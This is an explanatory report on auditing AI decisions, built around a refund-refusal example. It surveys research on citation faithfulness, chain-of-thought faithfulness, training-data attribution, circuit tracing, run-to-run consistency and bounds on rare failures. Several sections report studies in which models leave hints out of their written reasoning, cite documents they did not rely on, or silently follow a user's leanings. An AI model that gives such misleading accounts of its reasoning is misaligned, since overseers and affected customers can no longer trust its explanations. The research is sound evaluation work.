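Small effects take many runs to detect. The result for the name is consistent with no effect, but also with an effect of about ten points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point effect, the investigator would need about 3,900 runs of each version.

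Changing one fact at a time can also miss a cause when there are two. If the receipt was also unreadable, and either problem was enough for a refusal, correcting only the date or only the receipt would not change the outcome. The investigator would have to correct both to see any effect.

### Whether a source supports a claim, and whether the model used it

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that AI research agents should link every key claim to specific evidence, because a log of their actions is not enough. The refusal letter might similarly cite clause 4 of the returns policy. The customer could then check whether that clause sets a 30-day limit, but reading it wouldn't show whether the model relied on it.

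*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement. To be faithful, the document must also be among those the model retrieved and have had a causal effect on the statement. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can state this without relying on any document, then cite any document that agrees. That citation is correct but unfaithful, and it looks identical to a faithful one.

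*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) measured the first property. The researchers gave research questions to 14 models with web search, extracted each claim with its citation, fetched the cited page and had a language model judge whether the page supported the claim. For the 11 proprietary models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model. More searching lowered the share of supported claims. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, that share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

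These rates may make the systems look somewhat worse than they are, because the judge marked a claim as unsupported when it was uncertain, and the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, which the model may not have intended. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports different figures from other tests. Support on one benchmark ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research agent to 94% for Claude with search, while the best system on another scored 65% for citation quality. All these systems are older than the current ones. A shop would have to measure the rate for its own model and documents.

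Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Search Shapes Conclusions* that an agent can cite every source correctly and still reach a misleading conclusion, because its searches may have returned an unrepresentative part of the evidence.

To test whether a model cites the documents it actually used, Wallat and colleagues had a model answer a question with citations, copied a few words of its answer into a document it hadn't cited for them, and asked again. A model that passes should not switch to citing the altered document. Command R+, a large model built for this kind of work, cited the altered document in up to 57% of cases. *The Deterministic Horizon* quotes this as a rate for current systems, but it comes from one model and one set of questions.

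Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a better control. In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When they added four words, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

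The citation moved this way for 14.0% and 14.8% of claims on two sets of Wikipedia questions, 9.1% on a third and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Other researchers had trained three search agents from the same model by rewarding correct answers, and these agents did no better. Khan and Bhuyan would probably have detected an improvement of seven percentage points or more.

Their control matters because a raw count can be very misleading. When they planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence, the model cited that passage again 79% to 90% of the time. Without the planted words, the rate was 100%, because they had chosen only passages that the model cited. The high rate therefore doesn't by itself show that the planted words caused the citations.

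Khan and Bhuyan describe the moved citations as unfaithful, but they acknowledge that the model may be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the planted words do appear in the passage it cites. The test also doesn't show where the original answer came from. The model may have used the Ledger article the first time, and it may have answered from memory in cases where the citation didn't change. The 14% measures how often a few matching words can redirect a citation.

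Removing documents is a more direct test. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B which of its documents would change its answer most if removed, then removed each in turn and measured the change. The model named the right document on 26% of 200 questions, compared with about 11% expected from guessing among about nine documents per question. However, on Naphade's measure, all the documents together shifted this model's probability of answering "yes" by less than one percentage point on average, so often there may have been no important document to name.

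### Written reasoning and the hint experiment

Readers may treat a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, as an account of how the model reached its decision. Researchers usually test whether that account is accurate by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question. They first ask the question without the hint, and the model answers, say, B. They then ask it again with a line such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)". If the model switches to A, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its written reasoning mentions that influence.

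The best-known test of whether models acknowledge hints that change their answers is in Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), it used six kinds of hint on two standard question sets. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length doesn't indicate faithfulness.

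Young applied the same six kinds of hint to 12 open models and found rates between 39.7% and 89.9%. In a simple keyword count, the models acknowledged hints roughly 87.5% of the time in their reasoning, but only roughly 28.6% of the time in the text of their final answers. A customer who receives only the refusal letter therefore sees the less informative part of the output.

A later replication on the forum LessWrong, *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on*, covers 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. In some reports on its newer models, Anthropic had called such tests uninformative because the models no longer used the hints. The replication found that every model still followed some hints. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely acknowledged it. All 30 models were more likely to acknowledge a hint when it was wrong than when it was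 right, which suggests that a correct answer does not guarantee a full explanation.

The providers show only a summary of the reasoning for the newer Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models. If the summary of a refund decision doesn't mention the postcode, the model may have left it out of its reasoning, or the summary may have omitted it. Rates for these models are therefore not directly comparable with rates from raw reasoning.

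The rates also depend on who judges the reasoning. In the same replication, Claude 3 Opus judged DeepSeek-R1's reasoning much less faithful than Claude Opus 4.8 did on the same transcripts. The experimenters also found that DeepSeek-R1 followed wrong hints far less often than Anthropic had reported, and could not explain why. Young had earlier classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways and obtained rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The exact percentages deserve little weight, but in all of these studies, models leave out some of what influenced their answers.

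An agent gets much of its information from tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the source of information affects what a model's reasoning records. The study asked 15 open models questions on which opinions differ, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. The prompt also revealed the user's leanings, in identical wording, either in the user's message or in a tool result. Among the answers that followed those leanings, the study counted how often the model's reasoning recorded a decision to follow them.

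All 15 models disclosed this less often when the information came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. There was a related gap in how often the models silently followed the user's leanings. Telling them to name the source of each piece of information narrowed that gap on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models also became less open about information from the user's message.

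Gema and colleagues also used another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect from the transcripts when an answer had followed the user's leanings. Its AUC was 0.71 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. Giving it the reasoning as well as the prompt and answer raised the AUC by 0.01 to 0.02 when the information came from the user, but made no detectable difference when the information came from a tool.

In the refund system, the delivery date and the policy both come from tools. But a delivery date is a legitimate basis for refusing a refund, so the model has less reason to omit it than to omit that it was telling users what they wanted to hear. The finding is more worrying for information that should not affect the decision, such as a note in the customer's file about earlier complaints.

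### Matches and influence in the training data

A refund letter may also reflect what the model learned in training. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built OLMoTrace, a tool that compares a model's output with its entire training data. It works for the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the data. One of these models was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

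OLMoTrace looks for the longest stretches of the output that appear word for word in the model's training data. For speed, it uses an index that sorts the text starting at every position in the data, much as a dictionary sorts words. A single lookup then finds the longest match from any point in the output. OLMoTrace keeps the stretches that are long and contain rare words, about 15 for a 300-token letter, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how closely they relate to the whole conversation. The search took about 4.5 seconds for replies averaging 458 tokens.

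A match shows that the model's training data contained those words. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a match as a cause of the output or as evidence that the output is true. If the refusal letter contains "within 30 days of delivery", OLMoTrace might find that phrase on the websites of ten other shops, even if the model copied it from the policy in its prompt. The model could also have learned the idea from thousands of pages that word it differently.

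Exact matching misses those differently worded pages. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. It did well on snippets of 7 tokens. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than another method on a measure of how highly each ranked the true source, because every renamed variable breaks the match.

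Influence functions address causation more directly. They estimate how the probability of an output would change if one training document had counted slightly more. For an output $y$ and a training document $z$, the estimate is

$$I(z, y) = \nabla L(y)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

Here $L$ is the model's loss, which is high when the model assigns a text low probability, and $\nabla L$ lists how the loss changes with a small change in each of the model's weights. The matrix $H$ describes how $\nabla L$ changes as the weights change. A large positive value means that counting $z$ more heavily in training would have made $y$ more probable, even if the two share no phrases.

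The method is hard to scale. For a model with 8 billion weights, $H$ has 64 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. They also need $\nabla L(z)$ for every document they want to compare. Liu and colleagues consider the method intractable for trillions of tokens. The estimates also need checking, which *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) does by changing the training data identified as influential and observing whether the predicted part of the model still develops. A shop can't do any of this for a hosted model whose training data is secret.

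### Tracing the computation inside the model

Circuit tracing, a method from Anthropic, tries to follow a decision through the model's own calculations. *WASD* (2026) explains that the method first builds a replacement model, which approximates the original but has internal units, called features, that are easier to interpret. A feature might correspond to a missed deadline or an apology. For a given prompt, the method then produces an attribution graph, a network that shows how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output.

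*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) gives the formula for each link. The contribution of a feature $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active the feature is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the target. Suppose a "missed deadline" feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.3 to the token "refuse". It then contributes 1.2 to that token's logit of 2. If the other features in the graph add another 0.2, the graph accounts for 1.4 out of 2, or 70%, and the rest comes from parts of the calculation that the features don't capture. This share has to come with every graph, because each graph covers only one prompt.

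Even a high share can mislead. If the same feature also added 1.2 to the logit for "approve", it would have no effect on the choice between the two verdicts. To explain the verdict, an investigator has to trace the difference between the logits.

Another limit is that the replacement model freezes attention, as *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) notes. So the graph could show that the delivery date contributed to the refusal, but not why the model attended to that date and ignored the date the kettle failed.

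Researchers can check a graph by intervening in the original model. If reducing the "missed deadline" feature lowers the refusal rate over many runs, the graph was right about that feature. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* checks written reasoning by building such graphs for selected words and looking for disagreement between the graphs and the text. This could catch a false explanation that reads well, but it requires the model's weights, so the customer's expert could not do it for a closed model.

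### What an incomplete trace is worth

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint experiment is too strict. A model's computation is spread over a huge number of parallel operations, and any explanation in ordinary sentences has to leave most of them out. An explanation that omits the hint may therefore be incomplete rather than false. They found that the same reasoning often passed other tests of faithfulness. Models also mentioned the hint much more often when they were allowed more computation, in up to 90% of cases in some settings. Even when a model didn't mention the hint, the hint could affect the answer by changing the written reasoning, which shows that this reasoning helped produce the answer.

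*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns against trusting explanations because they are plausible. It argues that a model's written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy understanding of the model, and that anyone who relies on it for an important decision should verify it separately. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues still want people to use written reasoning for communication and monitoring, and Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all of it is faithful.

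What a model's reasoning mentions is much stronger evidence than what it omits. If the model writes that it refused because the postcode suggested fraud, the investigator has a specific claim to test. A refusal that doesn't mention the postcode may still have been influenced by it. Suppose the postcode influences one refusal in ten, and the model never mentions it in the other nine. If the model discloses the influence 25% of the time, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with hints, there is a 7.7% chance that the postcode influenced a refusal that doesn't mention it. If the model discloses the influence 90% of the time, the chance is 1.1%.

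A partial trace can save the investigator a lot of work, because a claim contains dozens of facts and testing each one takes hundreds of runs. It makes sense to start with the reasons the model gave, but the investigator may then stop there. Clause 4 sets a 30-day limit and the model's reasoning includes the 36 days, so the case looks resolved even if the same claim from another postcode would have succeeded.

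*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a method for finding such unstated factors and tests it on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. The method compares decisions on pairs of applications that differ in one characteristic, and counts how often the change turns a rejection into an acceptance and how often it does the reverse. Random variation should produce about equal numbers of switches in both directions, so a clear imbalance suggests that the characteristic affects the decisions. If the model's reasoning rarely mentions the characteristic, the method classifies it as an unstated bias. The tests found several such biases in the hiring task.

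## Measuring consistency across repeated runs

Suppose an investigator sends the kettle claim to the refund system 100 times and gets 100 letters. How consistent the system looks depends on whether the investigator compares the letters' wording, meaning or verdicts, or counts how many verdicts were right.

### Wording, meaning and verdict

The strictest measure is the exact-match rate, the share of repeated runs that produce identical text. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times on eight tasks and reported two agreement rates, one for the raw text and one for the answer extracted from it. If a model refused a request a hundred times, with different wording each time, the raw-text rate would be zero and the extracted-answer rate would be 100%.

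Measures based on wording are very sensitive to small changes. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) divided the number of distinct texts by the number of runs. For GPT-4o mini at temperature zero, this ratio was 0.24 when the prompt stayed the same and 0.57 when Nicholson reworded it slightly. At temperature 0.7 it was 0.99, so nearly every run produced a different text. As Nicholson acknowledges, such measures count a harmless paraphrase as a difference. They can also miss a serious difference. For example, "within 30 days" and "within 90 days" differ by a single word, but only the second would get the customer a refund.

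Researchers compare meanings using natural language inference, in which a model classifies whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents. Its metric estimates how much two runs starting from the same point would disagree over all the remaining steps, so it can give a warning before either run has finished. The metric's accuracy is limited by how well the model identifies contradictions.

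For refunds, comparing verdicts is simpler, but a system can repeat the same wrong verdict. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models each multiple-choice question ten times and called an answer consistent if it came up at least nine times. At temperature 0.3, Llama 3.3 70B answered 98% of the questions consistently, but for 18% of all questions the consistent answer was wrong.

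Agents also repeat their mistakes. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) compared a small Qwen model's actions across repeated attempts at airline customer-service tasks. The similarity score was 0.50 for tasks the model never solved and 0.46 for tasks it sometimes solved. An evaluator could not have used similarity alone to tell the two groups apart.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

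If somebody can check whether each run succeeded, the investigator can count successes. *τ-bench* (2024), a test for customer-service agents, contrasts two measures of success over $k$ runs. Pass@k is the probability that at least one run succeeds, which suits programming because a developer can generate several programs and keep one that passes the tests. Pass^k is the probability that all $k$ runs succeed. This measure suits customer service, where each customer gets only one run.

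If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

If a system has a 0.9 probability of success on each of five independent runs, the probability that it succeeds on all five is $0.9^5$, or about 0.59. The probability that it succeeds at least once is 0.99999.

| Success probability | At least one of 5 | All 5 | Two runs agree | Outcome consistency |
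|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In practice nobody knows $p$. A tester runs the task $n$ times, counts $c$ successes and works out the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes:

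$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With 18 successes in 20 runs, this gives 0.55 for $k = 5$. Raising the observed success rate of 0.9 to the fifth power gives 0.59, but that method overestimates on average. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds that the estimate is valid only if earlier runs do not affect later ones. If the first run refunds the kettle, the second starts with an order already refunded, so the tester has to reset the database between runs.

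Two systems with the same average success rate can differ greatly in consistency. One might succeed 90% of the time on every task, while another might always succeed on nine tasks in ten and always fail on the rest. Both average 90%, but their pass^5, the chance of succeeding on all five runs of a task, is 0.59 for the first and 0.90 for the second. The second system is easier to use safely because the shop can find the tasks it fails and give them to staff.

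Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, including refunds, with 20 runs per task. A run counted as a success only if it left the company's records in the right state. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs and completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. If its chance of success had been 66.5% on every task, it would have completed about 0.03% of them all 20 times, so its successes must be concentrated in tasks it can do dependably. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time. Many failed runs ended cleanly after valid actions, with no error message.

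*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models five times on each of 100 programming tasks. With partial credit for incomplete solutions, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But on 80 of the tasks, no model earned full marks in all five runs. Vrdoljak and colleagues chose tasks that are hard for current models, so that number would probably be lower for ordinary programming work.

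Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that average accuracy measures what a system can do, and they want developers to report how often all $k$ attempts succeed.

### A reliability profile for agents

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured consistency alongside robustness, predictability and safety. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. The first was GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, from which they used 165 tasks that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. The second was *τ-bench*, from which they used 26 of the original 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

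Rabanser and colleagues ran each agent five times on every task, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. They then reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. They used a separate model, GPT-4o, to check the records for broken rules.

Their outcome-consistency score is

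$$C = \frac{(2p_1 - 1)^2 + (2p_2 - 1)^2 + \dots + (2p_T - 1)^2}{T}$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks, $p_1$ is the share of successful runs on the first task, $p_2$ the share on the second, and so on. A system that always fails scores $(0 - 1)^2 = 1$, the same as one that always succeeds. A system that succeeds 90% of the time on every task scores $(1.8 - 1)^2 = 0.64$. The lowest score, zero, belongs to a system that succeeds half the time. Rabanser and colleagues designed the score this way to separate consistency from ability, so it means little without the accuracy beside it. It is also somewhat generous with only five runs. A system that succeeds at random half the time will usually get an uneven split, such as three successes and two failures, and its average score will be 0.20 instead of zero.

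Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and the newer ones were not reliably better on both benchmarks. Agents tended to take the same kinds of actions from run to run but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used varied a lot, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can approach a task in more ways.

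Robustness here is accuracy under altered conditions divided by normal accuracy. Most models lost little accuracy when tools failed or formats changed. Rewording the instructions reduced accuracy more, particularly on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead an agent to run a different search. The smaller effect of tool failures is surprising, but the simulated faults were fairly mild and covered only some of what goes wrong in real use.

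Recent models broke fewer safety rules in the airline tasks, where the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. The safety score is one minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations, with minor violations counted as 0.25 and severe ones as 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 10% of tasks scores 0.975, while one that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99. Most businesses would prefer the first agent despite its lower score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average can hide rare but severe violations.

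Their main conclusion is that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose steadily. The reliability gains were moderate on the airline tasks and barely visible on GAIA. This finding depends partly on how the overall score is calculated, since an agent scores lower if it takes different routes to the right result or varies in cost. But outcome consistency was also low when measured separately, so the scoring method doesn't fully explain the finding.

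Rabanser and colleagues list several other limits. They used two benchmarks, one agent program for each, and a language model to judge safety. Using temperature zero may also have made some agents look more consistent than they would be at their most accurate settings. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the findings may not describe current systems.

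### Whether an agent knows when it will fail

A shop could tolerate an inconsistent system if the system flagged its doubtful decisions. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the decisions it gives 80% confidence are right. To measure calibration, Rabanser and colleagues group the decisions by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps.

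Calibration alone may not help the shop much. Suppose the refund system says "90% confident" about every claim and is right about 90% of them. It is perfectly calibrated, but the shop can't tell which ten claims in a hundred to send to staff. That requires discrimination, meaning higher confidence in right decisions than in wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues measure discrimination with AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right decision had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

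The combined predictability score is one minus the average squared gap between confidence and result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. A system that always reports 90% confidence and succeeds 90% of the time would score 0.91, since $0.9 \times 0.1^2 + 0.1 \times 0.9^2 = 0.09$. That score looks excellent, but the system's confidence is the same whether it succeeds or fails, so a buyer should also ask for the AUC.

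Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. On GAIA, discrimination hardly improved, and some of the newest models were worse at it. On the airline tasks, discrimination generally improved, but most models' most confident answers were still no more accurate than a random selection of their answers. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. With 26 tasks, these results are noisy, and a shop would need to test the models' stated confidence on its own claims before using it to decide which claims staff should see.

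### Miller's argument against temperature zero

Testers often set the temperature to zero because they expect steadier scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against this unless they want to study the model at that setting.

If we treat the questions in a test as a random sample of all the questions that could have been asked, a score can vary because the sample contains easier or harder questions, and because the model may answer the same question differently on each run. Repeating each question and averaging the results reduces the variation between runs, but not the variation from the choice of questions.

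Miller's example is a true-or-false test on which the model's chance of a right answer, $x$, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The variance of $x$ is $1/12$. Luck on a single answer adds $x(1-x)$, which averages $1/6$. With $K$ answers per question at temperature 1, the variance per question is

$$\frac{1}{12} + \frac{1}{6K}$$

This variance falls from $1/4$ with one answer towards $1/12$ with many. At temperature zero, the model always gives its preferred answer, so every question with $x$ above 0.5 scores 1 and every other question scores 0. The variance is then $1/4$, and repeats don't reduce it because they return the same answer.

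| How the tester runs the model | Variance per question | Standard error with 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, one answer | 1/4 | 5.0 points |
| Temperature 1, two answers | 1/6 | 4.1 points |
| Temperature 1, four answers | 1/8 | 3.5 points |
| Temperature 1, very many answers | 1/12 | 2.9 points |
| Temperature zero, any number of answers | 1/4 | 5.0 points |

To match the fourth row at temperature zero, the tester would need three times as many questions.

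Setting the temperature to zero can also change the score. If $x$, the chance of a right answer, is spread evenly between one third and 1 across the questions, its average is two thirds. At temperature zero, the model gets three quarters of the questions right, because $x$ is above 0.5 for three quarters of them.

In this example, a tester who can collect only one answer per question loses no precision by testing at temperature zero rather than temperature 1. Temperature 1 gives more precision only when each question is repeated, and this advantage shrinks if the model is nearly certain on most questions. A team that runs its system at temperature zero should test it at that setting.

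Repetition also can't make up for a narrow test. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) cites another researcher's model of test reliability in which going from one repeat to 20 raised the reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. In *GYROval*'s own test of cultural values, changing details such as the role or topic moved some scores by more than a fifth of the scale, although the ranking of the models remained stable. A shop with money for 1,000 runs would usually learn more from running 200 different claims five times each than from running ten claims 100 times each.

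### Output drift in financial work

Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, measured how often models give the same output when a financial task is repeated. Five models answered questions about company filings, wrote client summaries in a fixed format, and turned requests into database queries. Each model did each task 16 times at temperature zero and 16 times at 0.2, for a total of 480 runs.

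At temperature zero, two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters produced identical text every time, while GPT-OSS-120B did so in 12.5% of runs. At temperature 0.2, database queries stayed stable, but answers about filings matched in only 25% to 75% of runs. Khatchadourian and Franco concluded that the small models suit all regulated tasks and classed GPT-OSS-120B as "non-compliant".

The results don't support such a firm rule. The study had only one model of the largest size, so the effect of size can't be separated from the effects of the model's other features or the software that served it. Sixteen matches out of 16 are also compatible with a true match rate as low as about 81%, by the method Khatchadourian and Franco use for their intervals. Pinhanez and colleagues found the opposite pattern at temperatures between 0.3 and 1, where models with 50 to 80 billion parameters gave far more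 consistent answers than small ones. A bank that has to treat identical loan applicants alike also needs the same decision for each, but not identical text.

Khatchadourian's later paper, *Replayable Financial Agents*, measures how often all runs of a case agree, both in the decision and in the steps behind it. On a task about faulty financial data, Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in every run on 84% of cases, but used the same sequence of tools in every run on only 26%. Full agreement becomes less likely as the number of runs grows. If one label has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the chance that all $k$ runs agree is $0.9^k + 0.1^k$, which is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight. A supplier could make the same system look much more consistent by running it fewer times.

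*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran two newer models three times on each of 100 invented compliance and data cases. The table gives the average share of runs that matched the most common result for their case.

| What the comparison covers | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Names of tools, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Names, inputs and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

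Even the top row's average of 95.1% could mean that the runs disagreed in nearly 15% of cases, because a case still scores 67% when only two of its three runs agree.

Some differences in the lower rows are harmless, such as a different phrase in a note to staff. Others affect the information the agent had. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and decided to escalate each time. But in one run it searched for earlier fixes with a slightly different term and found none, while in the other two it found an entry covering 50 similar cases. Khatchadourian had no independent check of whether the decisions were right, so the study can't show how often such differences lead to errors.

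Records can also agree fully even when they all omit the same information. When Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call from every record in a separate set of 48 runs, the records still agreed perfectly.

### Harmless, useful and unfair variation

As with the wording of a letter, most customers won't mind whether the agent looked up the order or the policy first. Some work needs variation. Rabanser and colleagues observe that a brainstorming tool that always gave the same ideas would be very consistent but not very useful. Variation also helps when an easy and trustworthy check can pick out a good attempt, which is the situation where pass@k applies.

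Disagreement between runs can also be a sign that an answer is wrong. When Pinhanez and colleagues raised the temperature of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.3 to 1, the share of questions it answered consistently fell from 79% to 50%, but the share of those consistent answers that were correct rose from 73% to 86%. Disagreement gave much less warning of errors with the larger Llama 3.3 70B, which still answered 94% of questions consistently at temperature 1 and got about one in six of those answers wrong.

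Variation becomes unfair when it determines how the system treats people, as with the identical kettle claims that get different verdicts at temperature 1. Pinhanez and colleagues say that in many countries, giving different answers to identical questions counts as deception or discrimination and may entitle customers to compensation. How far this applies to the kettle claims presumably depends on the country and on what the shop promised.

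Setting the temperature to zero would remove most of the differences between answers to identical requests, but customers rarely send identical requests. One writes "the kettle died after five weeks" and another "my kettle has stopped working, I bought it last month". If the decision depends on the phrasing, the shop still treats similar cases differently. If people who write less fluent English tend to use the phrasings that lead to rejection, the shop will keep rejecting their claims.

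The robustness score from Rabanser and colleagues could miss verdicts that change when a claim is reworded, because it compares average accuracy before and after rewording. If rewording turns ten right verdicts into wrong ones and ten wrong ones into right ones, the score is still a perfect 1, even though 20 customers got a different result. To check whether it is being fair, a shop should write each test claim in several ways, run each version several times, and count how often the verdict changes between versions. It should then subtract how often the verdict changes between runs of the same version, since those changes come from chance.

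## Estimating and bounding rare failures

Suppose the shop tests its refund system on ten different claims, checks every verdict against the facts and finds no mistakes. Ten tests are too few to rule out that the system gets one claim in four wrong.

### What a clean run of tests can show

Let $\varepsilon$ be the failure rate. If the tests succeed or fail independently of one another, the chance that all $N$ succeed is $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. A higher failure rate makes a clean run less likely, so the tester looks for the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

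$$(1-\varepsilon)^N = 0.05, \qquad \varepsilon = 1 - 0.05^{1/N}, \qquad N = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

With ten tests, $\varepsilon = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$. A system with a failure rate above 26% would pass all ten tests less than 5% of the time, so a tester who sees ten passes can rule out those rates with 95% confidence.

| Clean tests | Highest failure rate still possible |
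|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 2,995 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 299,572 | 1 in 100,000 |

For more than a few dozen tests, the limit is close to $3/N$, so lowering it tenfold takes ten times as many tests. The international safety standard IEC 61508 uses the same arithmetic. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the standard's table, where the strictest level requires 300,000 failure-free uses for 95% confidence and 460,000 for 99%.

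The 95% describes the test procedure. It means that software with a failure rate above the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing every test (Salako and Zhao, 2022, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*). It does not mean that this system has a 95% chance of being better than the limit. If a tester ran ten tests on each of twenty systems that all fail 26% of the time, they should expect about one system to pass all ten.

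A bound is still possible after a failure during testing, but it requires more tests. With one failure, bounding the failure rate at 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,740 tests instead of 2,995. If the shop then changes the system to fix the fault, it must restart the count from zero.

The tester also has to define what counts as a failure before starting. Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a failure definition, a stated range of operating conditions and documented evidence. They would count a system as successful when it detects that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person. That seems sensible, but the shop should report the share of claims referred alongside the failure rate, because a refund system could achieve a perfect record by referring every claim to staff.

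### How language models break the assumptions

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and come from real use, that the tester recognises every failure, and that the system does not change after testing.

A test that repeats the same prompts can have far fewer independent results than runs. Suppose a tester gives a system 30 claims 100 times each, and all 3,000 verdicts are correct. If the runs were independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be 0.1%. But the more success depends on the claim, the less information each repeat adds. If it depends entirely on the claim, the tester has only 30 independent results, and the limit is 9.5%.

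*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) estimates the chance that a single reply fails by repeatedly sampling replies to about 90 safety prompts at several temperatures. Models that looked similar after a few replies per prompt sometimes had quite different failure rates with more sampling. The method suits questions about one prompt that many people will send. But Broadwater warns that shared server conditions can correlate the replies, which makes the calculated uncertainty too small.

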